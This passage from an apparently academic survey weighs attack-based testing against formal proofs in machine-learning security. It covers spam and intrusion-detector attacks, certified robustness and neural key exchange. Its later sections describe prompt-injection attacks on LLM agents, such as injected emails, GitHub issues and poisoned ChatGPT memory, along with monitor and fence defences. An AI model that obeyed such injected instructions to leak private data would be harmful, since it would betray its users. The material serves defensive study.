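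No other set of $n$ changes lowers a linear score further, so here the testers' attack success rate $\hat S$ equals the true worst case $S^*$ for the messages tested. Computing it also takes little time, since the attack amounts to sorting a list of weights. The objection that full evaluation takes too much computation is therefore weak for simple models like this one.

The example also shows why a simulated attacker should not stop as soon as a message gets through. After nine changes the message scores −0.45 on filter B, and the developer could catch it again by blocking everything above −0.5, though this would also block some more legitimate mail. Biggio, Corona and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who pushes the score as low as the permitted changes allow. Much research on images has looked for the smallest change that fools a model. Biggio and Roli consider that search suitable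 for studying how sensitive a model is, but prefer the stronger attacker for judging its security.

### Three experiments

Biggio and colleagues tried the framework on spam filtering, identity checks and intrusion detection. For spam filtering, they trained filters on 10,000 emails from a public 2007 corpus and tested them on the next 10,000 in order of arrival. They compared eight linear models, using support vector machines and logistic regression, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. They measured how much spam each model caught, averaged over settings that blocked at most 10% of legitimate mail, because users mind losing mail more than receiving some spam. The simulated spammer knew every weight and used the attack described above.

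Without an attack, the eight models performed so similarly that a designer could have chosen any of them. Under attack they declined at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed clearly ahead of the others at every attack strength. But every model stopped catching any spam at some point between 30 and 50 changed words. The evaluation therefore gave a good reason to prefer one model, but not to call it secure against a spammer who knows the weights and can change fifty words. The attack edited the filter's record of which words occur, not the emails themselves, so the cap on changed words stood in for the requirement that a message stay readable.

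The second experiment tested a belief that sounds like common sense. Many people assumed that a system checking both face and fingerprint is safer against fakes than a system checking one of them, because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues took similarity scores for 517 people from a public collection. Their system combined the two scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a standard rule, which accepts a person when

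$$\frac{p(x_1\mid\text{genuine})}{p(x_1\mid\text{impostor})}\times\frac{p(x_2\mid\text{genuine})}{p(x_2\mid\text{impostor})}\ \ge\ t.$$

The threshold $t$ sets how strict the system is. The simulated impostor received a real user's score for one trait, which represented a perfect fake of that trait.

At a setting that accepts 90% of genuine users, the probability that the system accepted an impostor was 0.001 when nobody used fakes. It rose to about 0.10 with a perfect fake face and about 0.70 with a perfect fake fingerprint. This can happen because the rule multiplies two ratios, so an excellent match on one trait can make up for a poor match on the other. If a fake fingerprint gives a ratio of 10,000 and the impostor's own face gives 0.1, the product is 1,000, which meets any threshold up to that value.

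The second trait still gave some protection, since nine out of ten perfect fake faces failed. But the informal argument depended on an impostor having to fake both traits, and faking one could be enough. The researchers concede that assuming a perfect fake may be too pessimistic, so the exact probabilities are a poor guide to how often an impostor with a gelatine fingertip would succeed. They do show that the system's security depends on how hard fingerprints are to copy, which a designer could then check.

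In the third experiment, the attacker poisoned the training data of a network intrusion detector. The detector learned how often each byte value occurs in normal web packets and flagged packets that deviated from this pattern. The designer had to choose a parameter $\gamma$, which controls how closely the model fits individual training packets. To train the detector to accept certain planned intrusions, the attacker sent packets with the same bytes in a shuffled order. These have the same byte frequencies as the real intrusions, so the detector cannot distinguish the two. Because shuffled packets do no damage, nobody has a reason to discard them from the training data.

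The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets from one day, plus the poison, and tested it on 20,000 from the next day together with 205 malicious ones. Without poison, $\gamma=0.5$ looked slightly better than $\gamma=0.01$. Once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data (roughly 200 packets), $\gamma=0.5$ was worse, and its performance dropped sharply as more were added. With $\gamma=0.01$, performance hardly changed until the attacker supplied more than 30% of the training data. A high $\gamma$ makes the model form a narrow peak around each training packet, including the poisoned ones, so matching intrusions pass undetected. A low $\gamma$ gives a smoother model, so a few outlying packets have little influence.

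This result is based on only 205 intrusions and one server's traffic, so the 1% figure may not carry over to other networks. Even so, the designer can choose $\gamma$ by asking whether outsiders could supply 1% of the training packets. A designer who thinks they could should use the lower $\gamma$ and accept slightly lower everyday accuracy, while one who is sure they could not may keep the higher $\gamma$.

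A single measurement under attack would not have been enough in any of these cases, because the ranking of two models can depend on the strength of the attack. Biggio and Roli give another example from the vision system of a humanoid robot, which recognises 28 household objects. One defence made the system reject pictures that looked unlike its training data. This helped against slight alterations, so a test at only that strength would have made the defence look successful. It did not help against larger alterations, even though the altered pictures were still far from resembling a different object, and it caused some extra mistakes when there was no attack.

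### Checking that the attack is strong enough

Sorting the weights of a linear filter finds the best attack. For a deep neural network, testers have no such shortcut. Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidance mainly for image classifiers, where a common measure of robustness is the worst-case loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(y,f(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how much the attacker has altered the picture $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the most alteration allowed. Apart from the maximum, this is the same average that ordinary testing estimates. Testers can estimate an ordinary average from a few hundred samples, but computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable. They approximate it by searching for a harmful $x'$, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the search is.

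The most important advice in the guidance from Carlini and colleagues is to use adaptive attacks. Even advanced existing attacks are not enough at their default settings, because researchers developed and tuned them against earlier defences. Some defences distort the gradients that an attack follows, which is called gradient masking. The attack then fails even though images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can find them by querying the model or by following the gradient of a different function. Carlini and colleagues tell developers to ask why their defence might stop existing attacks from working properly, repair those attacks, and then try as hard as possible to break their own defence.

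The guidance also lists sanity checks for catching faulty attacks, many of which follow from simple logic. Let $\Phi_1(x)$ and $\Phi_2(x)$ be the changes that two attackers may make to an input $x$. If the second attacker can make every change the first can, so that $\Phi_1(x)\subseteq\Phi_2(x)$ for every $x$, then their true success rates must satisfy $S_1^*\le S_2^*$. If testers measure a lower rate for the more capable attacker, their attack is faulty. For example, an attack should never succeed less often when it is allowed to alter a picture more. Someone with full access to a model should also do at least as well as someone who can only query it, and Carlini and colleagues treat the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking.

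Other checks use cases where the answer is known in advance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may shift each of them by 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. If developers measure high accuracy at that strength, their attack has a bug. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, because it can replace the picture with one of something else. Doubling the number of search steps should not make the attack more successful. If it does, the original search stopped too early.

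Carlini and colleagues also recommend a different way to report results. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 pictures, and 10 pictures appear in both groups. Reporting the attacks separately gives a success rate of 40%. But a real attacker can try both, so the model is vulnerable on $40+40-10=70$ pictures. They recommend reporting the second figure, which comes closer to $S^*$. They also discourage the common claim that one defence is better against one attack and a rival is better against another, because an attacker will use whichever attack works.

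Even careful evaluators may miss their own mistakes, so the guidance is that they release their code and the exact trained model they tested. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the nine defences from one conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one is written to re-examine earlier proposals. Making re-examination easier might improve that ratio.

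The paper describes its checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, since some useless defences would probably satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not. Each item is included because it would have exposed the error in several known failed evaluations. The checklist is most useful to readers and reviewers who want to know where an evaluation may have gone wrong.

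### From images to language models

Researchers still follow this guidance. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist to justify using AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) ranks implementations of attacks so that testers can pick a strong one. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025) gives similar guidelines for defences against backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and later triggers. It recommends tuning every defence under comparison with equal effort, reporting the spread over several runs, and always including an adaptive attacker, which researchers sometimes omit.

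Language models are harder to test in this way. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that researchers designed the sanity checks for inputs they can vary continuously, such as pixel values. An unlimited attack on an image classifier must succeed, so a failure exposes a faulty test. But when the paper appeared, automated attacks on language models could fail even with no limit on the prompt, and breaking the models took considerable manual effort. Testers could therefore learn much less from a failed attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found no unified evaluation procedure across 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

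Part of the older advice still applies. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests eight defences on Google's Gemini 2.0 against adaptive and non-adaptive versions of three attacks. The adaptive version did as well or better in 16 of the 24 cases, and the paper recommends including adaptive attacks in the standard evaluation of defences. The non-adaptive version did better in the other eight. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the non-adaptive attack, so the adaptive searches must have missed a better option in those cases, and testers should run both versions.

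The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, has tried to standardise this work. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan for assessing the measures that keep users from getting harmful help from a model. The institute also published a template of concrete questions for developers to answer, hoping they will run safeguard evaluations in similar ways and present them in a form outsiders can use.

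*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the approach to monitors that check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its protocol names the defences to test and uses a public benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security cases. The attacker knows the monitor's policy and optimises against it. Testers record how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it has to ask the user for approval and how much the monitor slows it down. The protocol also specifies in advance how to interpret the results. If attacks almost never succeed even after strong optimisation, the monitors are meaningfully better than earlier defences. If the monitors fail as those defences did, their developers' published success rates were not measuring security.

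## The case for formal threat models and proofs

Even when testers carefully follow a protocol like the one for agent monitors, their result depends on which attacks they run. Advocates of formal proof want evidence that doesn't depend on that choice. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot accept that testing is good enough for naturally occurring inputs, but ask for verification where someone may deliberately choose the worst input.

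A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, because it concerns a class of attackers rather than a list of attacks. For example, against the linear spam filters discussed earlier, $n$ word changes can never lower a message's score by more than the sum of the $n$ most useful weights. If a spammer invents a new way of disguising words, the bound already covers it as long as it amounts to changing at most $n$ of them. To exceed the bound, the spammer has to violate one of its assumptions, such as the limit on word changes, so the defender at least knows to check those assumptions. Differential privacy provides a similar kind of guarantee by limiting how much any one person's data can affect what a model reveals.

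Kloft and Laskov (2010) go further in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, arguing that experiments cannot establish security at all, because security concerns what could happen and not only what happens on average. But they also doubt that one analysis could give useful results for every attack in every circumstance, so they recommend proofs about specific attacks on specific algorithms. They formalise the learner and the attacker, state the attacker's limits, derive the best attack, and then bound what it can achieve. The first three steps closely resemble the procedure of Biggio and colleagues, who then measure the damage on a test set instead of bounding it.

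### How far poisoned data can move a detector

The spherical detector that the Berkeley group analysed in 2006 kept all its training data. Network traffic changes, so a practical detector has to discard old data. Kloft and Laskov analysed a version that learns from a window of only $n$ points.

Let $c$ be the average of the points in the window and $r$ the radius of the sphere. The detector raises an alarm for any new point $x$ with $\lVert x-c\rVert>r$. If it accepts $x$, the new point replaces an older one, $x_{\text{old}}$, and the centre moves to

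$$c'=c+\frac{1}{n}\,(x-x_{\text{old}}).$$

The detector might discard the oldest point, a random one, or the one nearest to $x$. The easiest version to analyse subtracts the current centre instead of discarding a stored point, so $x_{\text{old}}=c$. Kloft and Laskov prove their main results for this version.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request $A$ that lies outside the sphere. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and always knows the exact position of the centre from listening in on the traffic. The attacker can send new points but can't change or delete old ones.

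The best attack follows from the geometry. Any point that the detector accepts lies within $r$ of the centre, so adding it moves the centre by at most $r/n$. The attacker gets all of that movement in the useful direction by placing each point on the line from $c$ to $A$, exactly at the edge of the sphere. Write $D_i$ for the distance, in radii, that the centre has moved towards $A$ after $i$ attack points. If the attacker supplies all the data, then

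$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}.$$

For the detector without a window, the corresponding bound is $D_i\le\ln(1+i/n)$, because each new point counts for less than the one before. Suppose both detectors start with 1,000 points and the attacker needs to move the centre by three radii. That takes 3,000 points against the detector with a window and about 19,000 against the one without. Kloft and Laskov conclude that the detector with a window isn't secure against an attacker who controls all the traffic. In their tests on real web requests, with a window of 250, such an attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the traffic.

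The picture changes when honest users send some of the traffic. Suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and from an honest user otherwise. An attack point pushes the centre forward by $1/n$ radii. Honest points lie, on average, at the original centre, so each one pulls the centre back by $D_i/n$ on average. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{i+1}]=\mathbb{E}[D_i]+\frac{1}{n}\Big(\nu-(1-\nu)\,\mathbb{E}[D_i]\Big).$$

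The push and the pull cancel when the displacement reaches $\nu/(1-\nu)$, and the expected displacement never exceeds that value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii on average. Kloft and Laskov also show that the variation around this average shrinks to zero as the window and the number of points grow.

They calculated what this means for 20 kinds of web exploit, using requests recorded at a German research institute. One exploit against Microsoft's web server lay 0.179 radii outside the sphere. Setting $\nu/(1-\nu)=0.179$ gives

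$$\nu=\frac{0.179}{1.179}\approx 0.152,$$

so the attacker needs about 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of this attack, an attacker with 14% failed and one with 16% succeeded. For the other exploits the threshold was lower, down to 5.5%.

With Kloft and Laskov's formula, an operator can measure how far outside the sphere an exploit lies and calculate the threshold for their own site, whereas the 1% threshold from the poisoning experiment of Biggio and colleagues is little guide to other networks. About 36 hostile requests a day would be enough for a successful attack on a website that gets 200 honest ones. On a very busy site, sending the same share of traffic could take more resources than the attack is worth.

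The calculation so far assumes that the detector goes on accepting every honest point after the sphere has moved. In practice some honest points would fall outside it and stop pulling the centre back, which helps the attacker. Kloft and Laskov's main theorem drops the assumption and adds a safeguard. If the false alarm rate rises above a limit $\alpha$, the detector returns to a safe state and stops learning for a while. The bound then becomes

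$$\mathbb{E}[D_i]\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.005$, the guaranteed threshold for the same exploit drops only slightly, from 15.2% to about 14.8%.

The safeguard makes the detector slower to adapt. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, so that the operator can estimate the false alarm rate before the detector learns from the data. They also leave out attackers who disguise an exploit as ordinary traffic and those who send junk to set off false alarms. A less obvious weakness is that the proof assumes honest traffic keeps the same average, even though the detector uses a window because honest traffic changes.

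### A guaranteed radius around a picture

Proofs about evasion must cover neural networks, which are much harder to analyse than a sphere. Goodfellow and Papernot describe an early verifier that could handle only networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later one scaled to large image classifiers by assuming that only some units matter for each input, so an attacker could get around the guarantee by using the units the verifier ignored.

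Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network's internals. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it. In their threat model, the attacker knows everything about the model and may add to a picture $x$ any change $\delta$ whose Euclidean length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, is below some radius $R$.

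The defender takes an ordinary classifier $f$ and makes many copies of the picture. They add random noise to every pixel value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and run $f$ on all the copies. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class with the most votes:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=k\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the winning class gets a vote with probability at least $p$, where $p>\tfrac12$. The theorem is that no change shorter than

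$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $R\approx0.64$.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. When the attacker changes the picture, the cloud moves but keeps its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap and the votes can't change arbitrarily. The most fragile classifier possible has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with a share $p$ of the cloud on the correct side. If the cloud moves a distance $d$ towards that boundary, the share on the correct side falls to

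$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big).$$

This stays above one half as long as $d<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves the winning class with at least 75% of the vote, and its share could drop to 50% only if the length reached 0.64. Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds for any network and any method of finding $\delta$.

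Nobody can calculate the vote exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 0.9. The guarantee for a picture can therefore be wrong, with a small probability that the defender chooses. Larger radii need more copies, so classifying one picture can mean running the network many thousands of times. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the same confidence gives $p\approx0.99993$ and a radius of about $3.8\sigma$.

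More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of test pictures correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classification. So at most 29% of the pictures were open to an attack of that size, counting those the classifier got wrong anyway. The true figure may be lower, since a picture without a guarantee may still be safe.

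A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to a picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each can change by less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The attacker could instead make larger changes to a few pixels, but a sticker on a road sign will usually change the picture by far more than 0.64.

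Goodfellow and Papernot had two general objections to guarantees about neighbourhoods. The first was that nobody can list in advance all the pictures whose neighbourhoods need checking. Smoothing largely answers this, because the defender can compute the radius around whatever picture arrives. If an attacker changed the picture by less than that radius, the original would have received the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong. Smoothing does not answer the second objection, which was that researchers choose small, regular neighbourhoods because people agree that everything inside them should have the same label, while the region that should share the label is probably larger and less regular.

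### Agents that read untrusted text

A prompt injection attacker can write an email of any length and content, so there is no small neighbourhood of inputs to certify. Defenders who want guarantees have mostly stopped trying to prove that the model will ignore instructions in the email. They assume that the model may follow them, and restrict what it can then do.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading. One language model receives the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads emails and web pages and answers questions about them, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks these tags against a policy before every tool call.

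Suppose a user asks the agent to find the dentist's email and put the appointment in the calendar. The plan is to search the inbox, extract the date with the quarantined model, and create the event. An instruction hidden in the email might make the quarantined model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox to a stranger, because the plan was complete before the agent opened the email. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for such agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Some tasks, such as "do what this email asks", are hard to plan before reading anything.

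*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as the attacker. The model may be fully compromised, have access to all the rules and split a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps. The agent must translate each intended action into a logical formula, which a solver checks against a fixed set of rules. An action that would break a rule does not run. The guarantee assumes that the model can't bypass this check or rewrite the rules, and a harmful action that no rule forbids still goes through. In the paper's own test with money transfers, no attack succeeded, and the core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

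Wu and colleagues also claim that training alone must leave some harmful behaviour within an attacker's reach, because the behaviour of such models is undecidable. This doesn't follow, because undecidability only rules out a general procedure that gives the correct answer for every model. A particular model could still be safe. They argue more convincingly that nobody has proved training is enough, while a monitor outside the model is simple enough to reason about.

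A true theorem can cover very little. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) considers agents that write new prompts for themselves while working on a task. Each new prompt gets only permissions that its parent also had, so permissions never grow along the chain of prompts. The paper gives four theorems about this scheme, each with a proof of a line or two. One of them, that no chain exceeds a maximum length, holds because the system rejects longer chains. The scheme stops an injection from acquiring new permissions. But if the user has let the agent read reports and send email, an injection could make it email a report to a stranger without violating any of the theorems. To catch such cases, the paper proposes asking a language model how far an action has drifted from the user's request, which is again an empirical defence.

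### Security relative to a reference agent

The stranger's email raises the question of what a proof about an agent should prove. Noninterference, a long-standing and strict definition of confidentiality, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the secrets. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that this is too strict for a useful agent. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times violates noninterference even when it does exactly what the user wants, because its replies depend on a private calendar. The usual remedy is a policy that lists what the system may release, but someone has to write a new policy for every task.

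An agent that obeys an injected instruction is not necessarily insecure. Suppose an attacker's email instructs the agent to send the user's free times. If the agent obeys, the attacker learns what an ordinary meeting request would also have revealed.

Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both run the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before reading any untrusted content, and the same monitor allows or denies each of their tool calls. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is secure relative to the reference agent if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. The idea comes from research on processors that run instructions ahead of time, where the reference is the same program running its instructions in order.

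In slightly simplified form, let $O_L(s,u)$ be what the attacker sees when the real agent runs with secret $s$ and reads the attacker's content $u$, and let $O_R(s,u)$ be the same for the reference agent. Relative security requires, for every two secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$, that

$$\exists u:\ O_L(s_1,u)\ne O_L(s_2,u)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\exists u':\ O_R(s_1,u')\ne O_R(s_2,u').$$

In other words, if an injection lets the attacker distinguish two secrets, some input $u'$, which may differ from $u$, must also let the attacker distinguish them without the model obeying an injection. The meeting assistant satisfies this definition because a genuine request lets the attacker distinguish the same secrets.

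Dongol illustrates this with two small agents. In Meeting Reply, the user has authorised the agent to send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and an injection makes it send the calendar to someone who has not requested one. The agent is relatively secure, though it has disobeyed the user. In Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the injection makes it include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent reveal the code, so this agent is not relatively secure.

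Allowing $u'$ to differ has a drawback. Suppose the task lets outsiders submit one guess at a four-digit code and tells them whether it was right, and an injection makes the agent send the whole code. Without an injection, an outsider could distinguish any two codes by guessing one of them, so the agent counts as relatively secure even though the attacker has learned far more than one guess would reveal. Dongol also defines a stricter, uniform version, in which $u'$ may depend on $u$ but not on the secrets, and this agent does not satisfy it.

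### The fence theorem

Leaky Summariser looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task does not need. An attacker sends an email instructing the model to put the account number in a web address on the attacker's site and fetch that address. If the model follows these instructions, the attacker can read the number from the request. The reference agent never fetches anything, so relative security fails.

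Fenced Summariser is the same agent with a monitor that revokes the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The model may still try to fetch the address, but the monitor silently denies the call and the attacker sees nothing.

The fence theorem extends this to every plan. If, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection can call, then the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of the messages they receive. The theorem does not require the model to be good at resisting attacks. The attacker decides which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them, and the injected call may include anything in the agent's memory. However, each injection must be a single call, and the attacker must fix the timing in advance.

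The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to follow, so both agents do the same thing. After that read, the monitor denies every injected call. A denied call changes nothing that the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait while it happens. Every other step comes from the plan, and the same monitor treats it the same way for both agents. The attacker therefore receives exactly the messages that the reference agent would have sent.

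Three variants show that the position of the fence matters. In each, the agent can send messages until the plan calls a lock, which prevents it from sending any more for the rest of the run.

| Agent | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read the secret, lock | An injected message can carry the secret out before the lock |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | The secret is safe, but an injected message can reveal private data already in memory |
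| Early Fence | Lock before reading the email | Secure against every injection that makes a single call |

A reviewer working informally could easily have approved Middle Fence, since the agent locks before it reads the secret. The proof attempt fails because the agent may have kept private data from an earlier session.

A fence also takes tools away from the user. An agent can't reply to an email it has read if the fence has revoked sending. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, so someone still has to measure how many tasks the agent completes.

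User approval is an alternative to revoking a tool. If the user approves a reply and the monitor then allows the next message, whatever it contains, an injection can send private data first and use up the approval, so the real reply never goes out. If the user instead approves the exact text, an injected message goes out only if it is identical to the approved reply, so the attacker learns nothing from the messages themselves. Someone who can time the steps may still learn whether the secret equals the reply, because the message then leaves one step early.

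### Twenty-five agents and their limits

Dongol proved security verdicts for 25 small agents in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Ten are secure and nine leak. For the other six, the verdict depends on conditions such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped to generate the roughly 31,600 lines of proof. Readers do not have to trust Claude's reasoning, because Isabelle checked the proofs, but they do have to trust that the formal definitions mean what Dongol says they mean. Dongol reports checking this by hand.

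These agents are test cases for the definitions and are much simpler than commercial products. "Secure" covers only the attack in the example unless the table of results gives a wider scope. For each of the nine leaks, the disproof gives two secrets, one attacker input and the observation that distinguishes the secrets. A tester could run the same test on a real system.

Two of the verdicts concern tags like CaMeL's. In one agent, the quarantined model drafts a reply after seeing both the user's private notes and the attacker's email. The monitor blocks anything derived from the notes, so the agent is secure whatever the model does, but the monitor also blocks a legitimate reply. In the other agent, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass the check, but an injected answer can make the choice depend on the notes.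 CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, which Dongol did not model. Dongol describes CaMeL's security as argued by design rather than proved.

Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it, was one of the twelve defences that adaptive attacks broke in 2025. Dongol proves that no reversible way of marking text is secure if the attacker may choose the model's behaviour, because for any model that obeys plain instructions, there is another that obeys the marked ones in the same way. A reversible marking can therefore be secure only under an assumption about the model, though the proof does not show how often a particular model would obey marked text.

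Dongol also modelled some reported attacks. In one, an outsider filed an issue on a public GitHub repository, and an agent that read it published data from the owner's private repositories in a pull request. Revoking the pull-request tool at the first untrusted read stops the leak, but also blocks any pull request the user wanted the agent to open afterwards. In another, an injected instruction got into ChatGPT's long-term memory and affected later conversations. A fence that restores tools at the start of each conversation fails here unless it counts loading the stored memory as an untrusted read.

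The ChatGPT case violates one of seven conditions that a real system must meet, which is that a fresh session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content. Other conditions are that every tool call goes through the monitor, a trusted program runs the plan, and attackers can't see refusals. The guarantee also doesn't cover a model that looks at a secret before deciding when to obey, or tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Agents whose model chooses each call as it goes are out of scope because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

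Relative security covers only information leaks. If an injected email makes an agent delete the user's files and the attacker learns nothing from the deletion, the agent can still satisfy relative security.

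## How informally analysed defences fared under attack

Most published defences have no supporting theorem, not even one as narrow as the fence theorem. The best evidence on whether an informal argument is enough comes from later attacks by other researchers who had studied the design.

### Neural key exchange

A key-exchange protocol lets two people agree on a secret key for encrypting their messages, even though an eavesdropper hears everything they send. The usual protocols rely on hard problems in number theory. *Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks* (Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter, 2001) proposed instead using two small neural networks that train each other.

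Each partner's network has three hidden units, and each unit has $N$ whole-number weights between $-L$ and $L$. The partners choose their starting weights at random and keep them secret. In every round, both networks receive the same public random input of +1s and −1s. Unit $k$ multiplies its inputs $x_k$ by its weights $w_k$, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum as $o_k$. Each partner announces only the product $O=o_1o_2o_3$.

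Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir, in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*, describe an equivalent version in which the partners change their weights only when their products agree. Each partner then adjusts the units whose sign matches the product,

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k-o_kx_k\quad\text{if } o_k=O,$$

and moves any weight that has gone past $L$ or $-L$ back to the limit. In simulations the two networks synchronised after about 400 rounds, and the partners could use the resulting weights as their key.

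Kanter and colleagues argued that an eavesdropper could not follow this process. Four combinations of hidden signs give the same product, so the eavesdropper doesn't know which units to adjust, and after $t$ training steps there are $4^t$ possible histories. They also cited a theorem that, for networks of this kind with fixed weights and $L=3$, nobody can learn anything about the weights from fewer than about $2.63N$ random examples. They then simulated one eavesdropper, who trained an identical network by the same rule. With $N=101$, this eavesdropper took on average about 125 times as long as the partners to reach the key. They had no proof, but wrote that the simulations and arguments gave "clear evidence that our key exchange protocol is secure".

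Klimov and colleagues agreed that this particular eavesdropper would fail, and worked out why. Take a network with two hidden units, and let $p$ be the probability that a unit in one network gives the same sign as its counterpart in another. The partners train only when their products agree, which happens when both units match or neither does. The chance that they make the same adjustment is therefore

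$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

The eavesdropper can't influence which rounds count, so their chance of making the same adjustment is only $p$. At $p=0.8$, this is 80%, compared with 94% for the partners. The partners' rate is high enough to pull them together, while an eavesdropper who gets fairly close tends to drift away again.

But an eavesdropper can do more than imitate the partners. Klimov and colleagues described three successful attacks and called the protocol "completely insecure". The first kept a population of up to 2,500 networks. It copied each network into four versions, one for each combination of hidden signs, and when the population grew too large it discarded the networks whose outputs disagreed with the partners'. In more than half of the trials, one of these networks had the key before the partners had fully synchronised. The second attack used a single network and corrected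 its most likely mistake by flipping the hidden sign whose weighted sum was closest to zero. With 100 random starts, at least one network synchronised faster than the partners did in over 90% of trials. The third tracked the probability of every possible value of every weight, and in most cases the correct values ended up with probabilities close to 1.

The theorem that Kanter and colleagues cited was true, but it was about recovering a network's initial weights, and the eavesdropper wants the final ones. The difference resembles that between finding the start and the end of a random walk along a corridor with a wall at each end. An observer who knows every step can't work out where the walker began, but after enough steps can tell where the walker is now, because the walls make walks from all possible starting points converge. The figure of $4^t$ was similarly misleading, since none of the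 three attacks had to go through the histories one by one.

The designers Kinzel and Kanter accepted in *Neural Cryptography* that an attack of this kind finds the key at $L=3$, but argued that the share of successful attackers falls exponentially as $L$ grows, while the partners' synchronisation time grows only as $L^2$. This is a better argument than the original one because it compares the effort needed to attack the protocol with the effort needed to use it, as cryptographers do. It still applied only to the attacks they had studied, and they acknowledged that nobody could prove there were no others. *Security of neural cryptography* (Mislovaty, Klein and colleagues, 2004), which Kanter and Kinzel co-wrote, then reported a new attack in which many cooperating attackers revealed the key. A later paper, *Genetic attack on neural cryptography*, argues that the protocol is secure against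 the population attack when $L$ is large enough, which is again a response to a known attack.

### InstaHide

Hospitals that want to train a model together may not be allowed to share their patients' scans. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed that each hospital disguise its images before using them for training. To disguise a private image $x_1$, the hospital blends it with $k-1$ others and flips the sign of about half the pixel values at random:

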